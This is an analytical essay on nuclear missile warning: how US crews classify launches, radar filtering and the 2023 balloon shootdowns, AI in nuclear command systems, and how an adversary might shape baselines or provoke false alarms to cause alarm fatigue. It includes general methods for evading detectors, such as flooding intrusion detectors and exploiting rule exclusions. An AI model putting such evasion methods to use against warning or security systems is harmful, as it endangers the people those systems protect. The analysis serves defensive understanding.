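A missile on course for a city has no innocent use, unlike ferries and blood supplies, which can have one until very late. The crews who watch for a nuclear attack look for the heat of rocket engines and for objects whose paths end in the country they defend. They see launches every day, because states test missiles, put satellites into orbit and fire shorter-range missiles in wars. None of those launches has been a nuclear attack. A rival's tests might therefore lead a warning system to treat launches as harmless, just as its exercises might lead one to treat troop movements as harmless.

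US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, set out how its crews handle launches in Strategic Instruction 534-16, dated September 2011. In 2018 it released a redacted copy to the Nautilus Institute, a research group that Peter Hayes directs. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026; NUDET means nuclear detonation) quotes much of the 111-page document. Strategic Command may have since replaced the instruction, and some of the equipment has changed, but Hayes thinks the main design still holds.

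### Detection, discrimination and notification

The instruction gives missile warning three roles. Detection means distinguishing a launch or a nuclear explosion from known satellites and from background noise, such as the aurora, solar glare or interference. Discrimination means using features such as the missile's position and direction to work out whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending command centres the details they need to make decisions.

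The system's performance in each role is tied to how many mistaken reports it produces. Strategic Command says this relationship can be adjusted, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Any alarm threshold involves the same trade-off.

Crews sort launches by what they could hit. A launch is a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces, allies or national security interests. A launch that could endanger none of these is a "non-threat missile event". A country's record of harmless launches is not part of either definition. American and Canadian launches planned in advance have their own category. Advance notice of foreign launches also helps, though in 1995 notice of a Norwegian research rocket did not reach the Russian crews who saw it.

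Crews make more mistakes when there are more launches to classify. According to Hayes, the crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado typically see 6 to 20 launches in a quiet shift, while combatants in recent wars may fire hundreds in a day. Suppose crews wrongly classify one harmless launch in 10,000 as a threat to North America. At 40 launches a day, they would make a false report about every 250 days. At 400 a day, they would make one about every 25 days, with no change in the sensors or the crews. To get back to one every 250 days, they would have to demand stronger evidence before reporting, which takes time and risks missing a real attack.

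### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

Infrared satellites can detect a missile's engines soon after launch. Ground radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England pick up the missile later, once it rises above their horizon. Military planners call the use of both "dual phenomenology", because heat and radar echoes are different physical effects. Something that fools one sensor, such as sunlight glinting off a cloud, is unlikely to fool the other at the same time and along the same path.

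Hayes reads the instruction as requiring both kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, but the passages he quotes are less explicit. They define "warning coverage" as the system's ability to detect long-range missiles with both kinds, and they rate each kind green if it covers at least 75% of the threat area. Both kinds could be rated green and overlap on only half of that area (75% + 75% − 100% = 50%). The real overlap is not public and may be much larger.

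A second kind of sensor protects against faults and illusions, and checks of the sensors helped crews recognise the false alerts of 1979–80. But a second sensor does much less to prevent crews from misjudging a test. A test missile gives off real heat and returns a real radar echo, so both sensors will correctly confirm the launch, and crews then have to distinguish a test from an attack.

### Why regional warning accepts more false reports

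The instruction uses "strategic missile warning" to mean detecting missiles on their way to North America, which is tactical warning under the definitions given earlier. Strategic Command contrasts strategic missile warning with theatre missile warning, which protects US troops and allies in a particular region.

A missile fired from 500 kilometres away lands in about six minutes, while one fired from another continent takes about half an hour. Regional commanders have therefore adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, in which crews report launches as fast as they can and the commanders accept that more of the reports will be false. But warning of an attack on North America has to be "unambiguous".

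The consequences of a false alarm also differ. Suppose a false alarm sends 10,000 soldiers to shelters for 15 minutes, wasting 2,500 working hours, and a true alarm saves 20 lives. Even if we valued a life only at its remaining working time, say 80,000 hours, sheltering would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeded 2,500 ÷ 1,600,000, or about 0.16%. But a false warning of a nuclear attack on North America could lead a president to consider firing nuclear weapons, and no amount of time saved would justify many such false warnings.

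In peacetime, crews in the regional system must take two separate actions to send a report, which helps prevent accidental reports. In a crisis or war, a site commander may reduce this to one, which saves time but removes a check when launches are most frequent. The regional and national systems share satellites and ground stations, and Hayes fears that an event in a regional conflict could escalate within minutes as the central system passes it on and amplifies it.

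### Why tests do not make an attack look routine

An adversary can shape a baseline only with things it is able to do in peacetime. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, makes this clear:

odds of attack afterwards = odds beforehand × P(observation | attack) ÷ P(observation | no attack)

The last term is the probability of seeing the same thing when no attack is coming. An adversary weakens an indicator by raising it.

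Suppose an analyst puts the odds of an attack at 1 to 10,000 and then sees most of a rival's mobile missile launchers leave their bases, as they certainly would before an attack. If the launchers also leave on one peacetime day in 1,000, the sighting raises the odds to 1 to 10. If the rival has started dispersing them on one peacetime day in 20, the same sighting raises the odds to only 1 to 500.

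To weaken the evidence of missiles flying towards North America in the same way, the rival would have to fire missiles at North America in peacetime. Ordinary tests increase the number of launches but not the number with threatening paths. The paths differ a great deal, too. When a missile flies a distance d, a small change of heading by an angle a (in radians) moves its impact point sideways by about

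R × sin(d ÷ R) × a

where R is the radius of the Earth. At a range of 8,000 kilometres, one degree moves the impact point by about 106 kilometres. If a test range is 3,000 kilometres to one side of the nearest defended territory, a missile aimed at the range must fly about 28 degrees away from the heading for an attack. A test missile can also fall short along the same heading, but then it must be slower or climb at a different angle when its engines stop, and the sensors can measure that as well.

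If a program learns from past launches, the effect of tests depends on what it is trained to detect. Every test helps a program trained to detect missiles, because it provides another real example of one. But a program trained to detect attacks would learn from the same data that launches from a particular base had always been harmless, so a rival could mislead it by testing often.

### Launches that could still mislead

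Checking warnings against past launches creates a different weakness. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles. A rival's own tests supply many of those signatures. A missile that the rival has never tested in view of the satellites would match nothing on record, though testing a missile often cannot make it invisible. A match is therefore good evidence that a launch is real, but the lack of one is little reason to dismiss the warning.

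Some tests do follow threatening paths. North Korea fired missiles over Japan in 2017 and 2022, and all of them fell in the Pacific. Launches like these meet the instruction's definition of a threat because they could endanger an ally. Each harmless launch also adds to a record of missiles that headed toward Japan and turned out to be tests. A crew that relied on this record might hesitate over a real attack on the same heading, although the missile's speed after its engines stopped would still show where it would land.

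Weapons in orbit are another partial exception. From 1969 to 1983 the Soviet Union deployed a missile that could put a nuclear warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed a full orbit. Launching such a weapon can resemble launching a satellite, and its path need not point to a target until the warhead leaves orbit. Frequent satellite launches would make the start of such an attack look more ordinary.

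The physical argument is weakest for weapons that are neither hot nor fast. Hayes doubts that a warning system built around ballistic missiles can keep up with cruise missiles, drones and other autonomous vehicles. In the clearest public example of American radars missing an object because of their settings, the object was slower than any of these.

### Radar filters and the Chinese balloon of 2023

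The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters, watches for aircraft as well as missiles. Its radars also pick up birds, weather and much else that is harmless. At a briefing on 12 February 2023, its commander, General Glen VanHerck, said that operators set "velocity gates" to screen out slow-moving objects (Department of Defense, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, 2023). They also filter by altitude and, according to FlightGlobal, by size. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian major general, told PBS that the unfiltered data can overwhelm operators, so they remove whatever does not fit the threats they expect.

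*Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025) reports that Chinese balloons came near Texas, Florida, Hawaii and Guam between 2016 and 2020. NORAD had not expected balloons, and it learned of those flights from intelligence agencies rather than from its own sensors. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, called this a "domain awareness gap". On 27 January 2023, the US command in the Pacific alerted NORAD to another Chinese balloon, about 60 metres tall. It crossed Alaska, western Canada and the United States before a fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

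NORAD then adjusted its filters to show smaller and slower objects. Between 10 and 12 February, fighters shot down three more objects, over Alaska, Yukon and Lake Huron. Before the balloon, NORAD had not shot down anything over North America in almost 65 years. Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defense, said the radar changes might partly explain the increase in detections. VanHerck added that everyone was also looking harder, so the effect of the filters alone is unknown.

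VanHerck judged that none of the three objects was a military threat. Task & Purpose reported a theory that the one over Yukon belonged to a hobby balloon club in Illinois. On 16 February President Biden said that intelligence agencies thought all three were most likely balloons used for business, recreation or research. Pilots and radar operators also struggled with what the new settings revealed. On the evening of 11 February, fighters searched for a radar contact over Montana but found nothing, and then the radar lost it. It was probably the object that fighters shot down over Lake Huron the next day.

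Officials knew that the first balloon was Chinese and watched it cross the continent, but they shot down the three unidentified objects soon after detecting them. They did so partly because the smaller objects flew low enough to endanger airliners. Uncertainty also made officials more cautious, so the looser filters led them to use missiles against objects that were probably harmless. A Chinese diplomat later said that nearly 1,000 weather balloons are launched worldwide each day and asked whether the United States would shoot them all down. The diplomat was defending a spy balloon, but the figure helps explain why operators had wanted filters.

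There is no public evidence that China shaped these filters, which people had set with bombers and missiles in mind. The earlier balloons are very unlikely to have changed what NORAD's sensors treated as normal, because the sensors had not detected them. In its first public statement about the 2023 balloon, the Pentagon did mention that officials had observed similar flights over several years, but it is not known whether this precedent made anyone less concerned.

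A speed gate set to remove birds and balloons could not remove a long-range ballistic missile, which travels at about 7 kilometres per second, more than 150 times as fast as an object moving at 100 miles per hour. Cruise missiles and drones are much closer in speed to the aircraft and clutter around them, and an adversary can fly similar craft near a border in peacetime.

### Nuclear exercises and strategic warning

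Before a launch, warning of a nuclear attack has to come from signs of preparation. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, list unusual activity in an adversary's military posture among the things early warning might detect. Bombers might disperse to more airfields, submarines might leave port, and commanders might send more messages or send them differently. Nuclear forces also do these things in exercises and alerts, so an adversary can make such activity more common in peacetime.

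Russian bomber patrols are an example. Glesby and Lackenbauer date the start of the current long-range patrols around the Arctic and Pacific coasts of North America to 2007. After almost twenty years, another patrol gives little indication of whether an attack is coming, unless it differs from earlier ones in size, route or timing. Russia may not have intended this effect.

Blackwell (2020), in *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance*, counts 208 land-based Cold War nuclear exercises between 1951 and 1990, 113 by the United States and 95 by the Soviet Union. Soviet logistics exercises often moved real nuclear weapons, so even some of the most alarming preparations had peacetime precedents. But there were only ten logistics exercises in forty years, too few to make such movements routine.

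After 95 exercises without an attack, the rule of succession gives a 1 in 97 chance, or about 1%, that the next one is cover for an attack. As in the Israeli case, the true chance was probably lower. Israel could have justified mobilising at a probability that low, but putting nuclear forces on alert could make the other side fear a first strike. A nuclear power therefore needs stronger evidence before it responds visibly, which makes it easier for an adversary to hide preparations among exercises.

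The exercises did not reassure everyone who watched them. During the 1960s, US intelligence observed that Warsaw Pact forces began using nuclear weapons at the same point in their exercises as NATO did, usually within the first two days of fighting. The United States and its allies concluded that the Soviet Union would use nuclear weapons first and early in a war, but some American analysts persuaded themselves from the same evidence that a real war would be different.

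Blackwell concludes that each side also misunderstood the other's capabilities and intentions, despite watching its exercises. American troops found in exercises that two of their small nuclear weapons, a demolition charge and a recoilless rifle, were almost useless, while Soviet observers became convinced that these weapons were highly effective. Soviet exercise scripts always had NATO about to strike first, which Blackwell interprets as an attempt to hide Moscow's own intention to strike first. He lacked the records to compare what one side meant by each exercise with what the other perceived, so his study can't show whether repetition made either side less alert.

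### AI in nuclear warning, 2025 and 2026

Accounts differ on how far AI has entered missile warning. Saltini and her co-authors report that in March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, called AI "central" to modernising American nuclear command systems and said that people would keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons. They expect AI to combine data from different sensors and reduce false alarms, and they think it highly likely that developers have already begun to add advanced AI. Their evidence for this is indirect and includes agreements between AI companies and nuclear weapons laboratories, which cover research and model testing rather than missile warning. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

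Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the US Space Force remove false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. A rival's test launches should do little to impair that judgement.

*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a newer and more ambitious project from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The unit's tender asks for software that combines video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software should reveal "predictive threat behaviors", attach a confidence score to each alert, and display results within five seconds of receiving the data. The unit also complains that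 existing tools have trouble keeping their threat models current. Software that predicts behaviour has to learn from past behaviour, so a rival's routine could mislead it.

Officers in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* stress that people will always take part in or supervise nuclear decisions, but this does not ensure that those people have sound information. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI across the command system may give leaders false confidence in the information they use to understand events. Experts at a February 2026 roundtable saw considerable scope for policies to reduce the risks from AI in nuclear command systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

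Andrew Fishberg, a doctoral student in robotics and AI, distinguishes between these uses and sorts automation into six levels in his essay *Is AI "Worth the Squeeze" for NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications). The essay is part of Ahmed, Badu and colleagues' *On the Horizon* (2025).

| Level | What the software does | What could justify trusting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Compares sensor signals with preset thresholds | Decades of use and an established safety culture |
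| 1 | Applies machine learning to sensor data | Mathematical proof, if its assumptions are right |
| 2 | Combines and summarises many kinds of information | Explanations and audits, with much weaker guarantees |
| 3 | Recommends actions | As level 2, with more reliance on the software |
| 4 | Gathers information and recommends actions for a person to approve | As level 3, with a risk that the person becomes a rubber stamp |
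| 5 | Runs the whole process, including the launch | Nothing yet, and US policy rules it out |

Testing alone cannot show that such software is safe enough. To be 95% confident that a detector gives less than one false warning a century on average, engineers would have to run it for about 300 years without a false warning, because e^(−300 ÷ 100) is about 0.05. Fishberg similarly argues that proving a self-driving car is 1,000 times safer than a human driver would take a billion hours of driving, and that any change to the system would restart the count. A detector that retrained every week would therefore never build up more than a week of testing.

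Engineers could instead use formal verification, in which they describe the system and its surroundings mathematically and then prove that a requirement holds for every case the description allows. For a level 1 missile detector, they might try to prove that it always reports an object above a certain speed on a path that ends in North America. Harmless test launches would not weaken that proof, however many there were. The engineers would have to repeat the proof whenever the detector retrained, but they would not have to wait centuries for data. The proof would not guarantee detection if the mathematical description were wrong, for example because it left out a new kind of missile.

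Such a requirement is much harder to write for level 2, where software might combine troop movements, trade data, government statements and satellite images. Nobody can easily express in mathematics that a program must never mistake attack preparations for an exercise, because for days or weeks the two may consist of the same movements. Fishberg's guarantees are therefore weakest where baseline shaping is the greatest threat, though he does not make this connection himself. He warns about poisoned training data in language models and about detectors that fail more often on certain patterns, but he does not discuss a rival that misleads a detector through its own real behaviour.

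A clear statement of that concern for nuclear warning is hard to find. Hayes comes closest when he writes that the fitness of the American system is "as much in the hands of US adversaries", because each side "tunes" its nuclear command system to the other's behaviour. He worries that a poorly tuned system could lead to an accidental war, but he does not suggest that a rival might change its behaviour to mistune the American one.

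## Provoking false alarms to wear down the response

A rival that cannot make its preparations look ordinary can provoke false alarms instead. These first cause alarm fatigue, and the defender's organisation may then raise the alarm threshold or switch off the noisiest alarms. Either change increases missed detections.

Such alarms can be easy to cause. On 26 October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people, according to Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*. The alert went out because the explosion resembled an earthquake, not because anyone had hacked the system or meant to fool it.

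### What a higher threshold costs

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and machines pick out signals from noise, shows what happens when an organisation raises its threshold. Suppose that a detector gives each day a score. On ordinary days the scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. On days of attack preparation they follow a curve of the same shape centred on a higher number, d′ ("d-prime"). If the alarm sounds whenever the score exceeds a threshold t, then

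false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

share of preparations missed = Φ(t − d′)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The detector used earlier to explain base rates caught 99% of preparations and raised a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary days, which corresponds to a d′ of 5.4 and a threshold of 3.1.

| Threshold | False alarms in 10,000 ordinary days | Preparations missed |
|---|---|---|
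| 2.3 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 3.1 | 10 | 1% |
| 3.7 | 1 | 4.5% |
| 4.3 | 0.1 | 12% |

Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other, and only a larger d′ would reduce both.

The theory also gives the best threshold. The detector should raise an alarm when

P(score | attack) ÷ P(score | no attack) > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

where p is the share of days on which preparations are under way. If p is 1 in 10,000 and a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, the right-hand side is about 1 and the best threshold is 2.7, midway between the curves. The detector then misses 0.3% of preparations. If each false alarm becomes ten times as expensive, the best threshold rises to 3.1 and the detector misses 1.1%. A rival that makes false alarms more expensive can therefore cause even a perfectly rational defender to accept more misses.

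Raising the threshold is less effective against provoked alarms than against accidental ones. Accidental alarms mostly score just above the threshold, so a small increase removes many of them, but a rival can choose activity that scores much higher. If its provocations score 4 on average, the defender would have to raise the threshold to about 5.3 to screen out nine out of ten of them, and would then miss 45% of real preparations. If the provocations look exactly like real preparations, any threshold removes the same share of both.

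### One provoked alarm every ten days

In the earlier example, 10,000 days brought one real alarm and ten false ones, so about 9% of alarms were real. If an adversary provokes one extra alarm every ten days, it adds 1,000 false alarms:

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001

The detector still catches 99% of preparations, but only about 0.1% of alarms are now real. An alarm still raises the chance of an attack tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. Before the provocations, it raised that chance about 900-fold.

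How much this matters depends on the cost of responding. By the rule used earlier for Israel's mobilisation in 1973, a defender should respond when the cost, divided by the loss the response would prevent, is less than the probability of attack. If that probability is 9%, even fairly expensive precautions are worthwhile. At 0.1%, a precaution must cost less than a thousandth of the loss it would prevent. A telephone call or a second look at the radar usually costs less than that, but calling up reservists may not. An adversary who provokes alarms this often therefore makes large responses hard to justify, but small ones remain worthwhile as long as people keep making them.

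### Laboratory experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, author of *Cry Wolf* (1984), studied false alarms by threatening volunteers with electric shocks. He cancelled a threat, made a similar one, and measured how much fear the second one caused. He found a strong and reliable false-alarm effect, in which the cancelled threat reduced fear of the next one. In some experiments, volunteers could also protect themselves. Three warnings filled the three minutes before the shock, and most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz distinguished fear from protective behaviour, and a duty officer who is less afraid may still follow the checklist.

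Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured responses directly in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They found that about 90% of people matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be real. For example, people who expected a quarter of alarms to be real responded to about a quarter. The rest responded to all alarms or to none.

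Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is a poor strategy when alarms look alike. If a quarter of alarms are real and a person responds to a random quarter, they handle 62.5% correctly (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). They miss three-quarters of the attacks and still waste time on false alarms. Ignoring every alarm would be correct 75% of the time, and responding to every alarm would catch every attack. If only 0.1% of alarms were real, a person using this strategy would respond to one in a thousand.

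False alarms also slow people's responses. Later researchers cite as evidence *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), which tested how response time depends on the share of warnings that are real. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots did a task like flying while an alert system monitored for other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with fewer alerts and did better at the flying task, because ignoring alerts left them more attention for it.

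*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) used a task closer to an analyst's work. Fifty-two volunteers, recruited mostly through computing courses and mailing lists at an American university, judged alarms about users who seemed to have logged in from two distant cities with too little time to travel between them. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

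| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms shown to each person | 25 | 7 |
| Median share of real alarms caught | 83% | 86% |
| Mean share of real alarms caught | 78% | 69% |
| Median share of reported alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The second group worked more slowly and passed on many more false alarms, but did not catch significantly fewer real ones. This is weak evidence that false alarms don't harm detection, because mean detection was nine points lower, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in ten, and each person in the second group saw only seven real alarms. The session also lasted less than an hour, while alarm fatigue can build up over months. In a 2018 study, Sawyer and Hancock found that people missed more malicious emails, but only when 99% of the alarms were false. For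 the defender in the example above, who faces one provoked alarm every ten days, the share of false alarms would be well above that.

### Controllers, tornadoes and icy roads

The best-known case in which many false alarms did no visible harm is from air traffic control. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar tracks around 495 alerts that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real or that responses were slower. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

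These controllers could see the aircraft on their own screens, so they did not need the alert to notice most conflicts. They relied on it more when a conflict was hard to visualise. A missile-warning crew can check sensor data in much the same way, but an analyst watching a foreign garrison may have little besides the images that set off the alarm. A determined adversary could also cause a much higher rate of false alerts than these controllers faced.

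Tornado warnings give the opposite result. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. This effect was about as large as that of warning time, so forecasters could not have saved lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes. The study is observational, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that the statistics did not capture. But unlike most laboratory studies, which measure button presses over an hour, it measures deaths and injuries over 19 years.

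*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a controlled task about icy roads, which LeClerc describes in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). Students played a road manager over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised when to salt, and LeClerc varied its threshold for doing so. The table gives the average expected cost per night for the 354 students in the analysis.

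| Computer advised salting at a freezing chance of | Advice that proved false | Cost with advice alone | Cost with advice and the chance of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who saw only a temperature forecast also had an average cost of $1,084. Advice at the 10% threshold therefore saved students nothing on average, although following it exactly would have cut their cost to about $963. Reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference. Showing the chance of freezing helped at every threshold, and at the 20% threshold it also made students significantly more likely to follow the advice. The experiment tested only a narrow range of false-alarm rates, so it provides no evidence about rates of 99% or 99.9%.

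People may also misjudge how many false alarms they have had. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu in Japan, found no significant relationship between the actual share of false warnings in a municipality and the share residents perceived. Residents who thought false warnings were common were less likely to evacuate, though the effect was weaker among those who felt relieved or pleased by a false alarm. An adversary might therefore gain more from one humiliating false alarm that people remember than from many they barely notice.

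Recent reviews still disagree. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, write that false alarms generally do not make people less likely to respond properly if they understand the basis for the warning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that warnings become less effective over time for hazards with many false alarms. An August 2026 paper on volcanoes, *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, may help to explain the difference, since it argues that trust falls most when people read an alert as a yes-or-no prediction. Research on drivers is also mixed, according to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*

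Hospitals provide the clearest recent evidence of harm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and sometimes switched them off.

The evidence suggests that false alarms do the most damage when they greatly outnumber real ones and people have no quick way to check whether an alarm is real. Nearly all of this evidence concerns accidental false alarms, and people might respond differently if they knew an enemy was causing them.

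### Flooding intrusion detectors

Computer networks are one place where people have provoked false alarms on purpose. Many intrusion detectors compare traffic with lists of known attack patterns, and some of these lists are public. Around 2001, programmers released tools that used the lists to generate harmless traffic matching the patterns. The tools could flood a detector with false alarms, and a real intrusion might go unnoticed among them. Developers responded by making detectors ignore packets that did not belong to a properly opened connection, which stopped the crudest floods. Two decades later, the Professional Security trade article *Alert fatigue is now a systemic risk* still describes attackers exploiting alert fatigue, but there is little public data on how often they cause it deliberately.

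Analysts have a heavy load even without a deliberate flood of false alarms. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined 115 million alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% were connected to successful attacks. Its security team had nine people. At 15.6 seconds per alert, the average for the faster group in the experiment on impossible logins, reading 24,000 alerts would take 104 hours, but nine people working eight hours each have a total of 72. From 2020 the centre blocked some sources automatically.

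At least 27% of the alerts came from failed attacks, so attackers were already generating a large part of the load, though not necessarily to tire anyone. Another 49% came from events that the detector had identified correctly but that had a legitimate explanation. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period triggered no alerts. Yang and colleagues mention the theft of data from the American retailer Target as a case in which security staff failed to act on alerts.

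Other organisations report very different numbers of alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives a median of about 100 a day and nearly 1,000 for the largest environments, though it also cites reports of well over 10,000. Some of the difference comes from what each organisation counts. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a company network where a single tool produced 15,060 alerts in one week, all from six detection rules. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) identifies the rarity of real attacks as a main cause of alert fatigue, and the arithmetic is the same as in the missile and troop examples.

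The best evidence on how organisations respond to this load comes from *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), which examines nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alarm in particular circumstances. Sigma's maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

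Each exclusion may have been sensible, but together they leave gaps. An attacker with no special privileges could name a program to match 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name. Maintainers were at least as willing to keep an exclusion when the rule was the collection's only one for a type of attack. An adversary who provokes alarms in one way might therefore get a lasting exclusion for that behaviour. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran do not show that anyone has done this, and a military warning service may review its settings more carefully than the volunteers and companies who maintain public rules.

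### The North American missile alerts of 1979 and 1980

Nuclear warning crews handled many alarms during the Cold War that nobody had provoked. When sensors detected a launch, the Pentagon's command centre opened a Missile Display Conference, a call with NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's director then quickly told the others whether the launch threatened North America. If it might, they moved to a Threat Assessment Conference. An opinion article by Warrior Maven cites a Senate inquiry's October 1980 finding that nobody had ever convened the next level, a Missile Attack Conference.

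The usual published count for January 1979 to June 1980 is 3,703 routine conferences, nearly seven a day, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats. Only a handful of events led to a Threat Assessment Conference. An adversary who provoked one alarm every ten days would have caused about 55 alarms over the same period. These would have increased the number of routine conferences by only 1.5%, but they would have increased the number of Threat Assessment Conferences more than tenfold if each had led to one. Provoked alarms do the most damage at the level where alarms are normally rare, but to reach that level an adversary has to do something that looks much more like an attack.

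On the night of 14 March 1980, sensors detected Soviet missiles launched from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a memo to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, called such launches "not unusual". But one of the missiles appeared able to reach Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon, so the commands held a Threat Assessment Conference before dismissing the threat. Nothing in the memo suggests that Moscow wanted to cause an alarm, but the episode shows that a real launch can cause a serious one without hitting anything.

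The more famous alarms came from computers. On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, also from the archive, describes how Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traced the error to test data that had entered the live warning system. UPI (2019) reports three more false alarms in May and June 1980, which officials blamed on a failed computer chip and faulty messages.

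On 3 June the Pentagon held a Threat Assessment Conference, and Strategic Air Command put its bomber crews on alert. The alert ended 33 minutes after the first false display. Engineers then left the computers in the same configuration and added software to catch the fault. When it returned three days later, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and the screen at the Pentagon's alternate command post showed 2,020. On both days, duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start because their sensors showed nothing, but they still sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

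There is little sign of alarm fatigue here. Bomber crews responded on 6 June even though they had responded to a false alarm three days earlier. But the Pentagon opened only a Missile Display Conference the second time, which could reflect growing scepticism or a better understanding of the fault. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", so repeated alarms had made senior officials more worried. The GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

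If an adversary fired real missiles as a provocation, crews would have to judge the launch from the missiles' paths, as they did in March. Checking the sensors would not expose the provocation, just as it does not expose a test launch.

### How provocation can backfire

Provoked alarms can train the defender. It can use each one to practise the response, find broken equipment and correct mistakes, as Israel did when it formed new units early during the 1973 alert. This practice may make a defender faster at responding without making it better at recognising an attack. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* cites an experiment by Dutt and colleagues that trained one group on alarms that were real 52% of the time and another on alarms that were real 12% of the time. When both groups judged a new set, the first group caught more attacks and raised fewer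 false alarms.

The provoker also gives away information. To set off a serious alarm, it must act in ways that resemble its attack preparations, and the defender can study which units move, which radios they use and how long everything takes. In a computer network, the number of alarms can also be a clue. Uetz and colleagues tested ways to rank alerts by risk, some of which rank alerts higher when they accumulate on one machine or come from many different rules. Their combined method placed a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for a ranking by severity alone. Under such a system, a flood of false alarms on one machine could draw the defender's attention to that machine. The attacker could flood a different machine instead, but the defender could then separate the false alarms from the real attack more easily.

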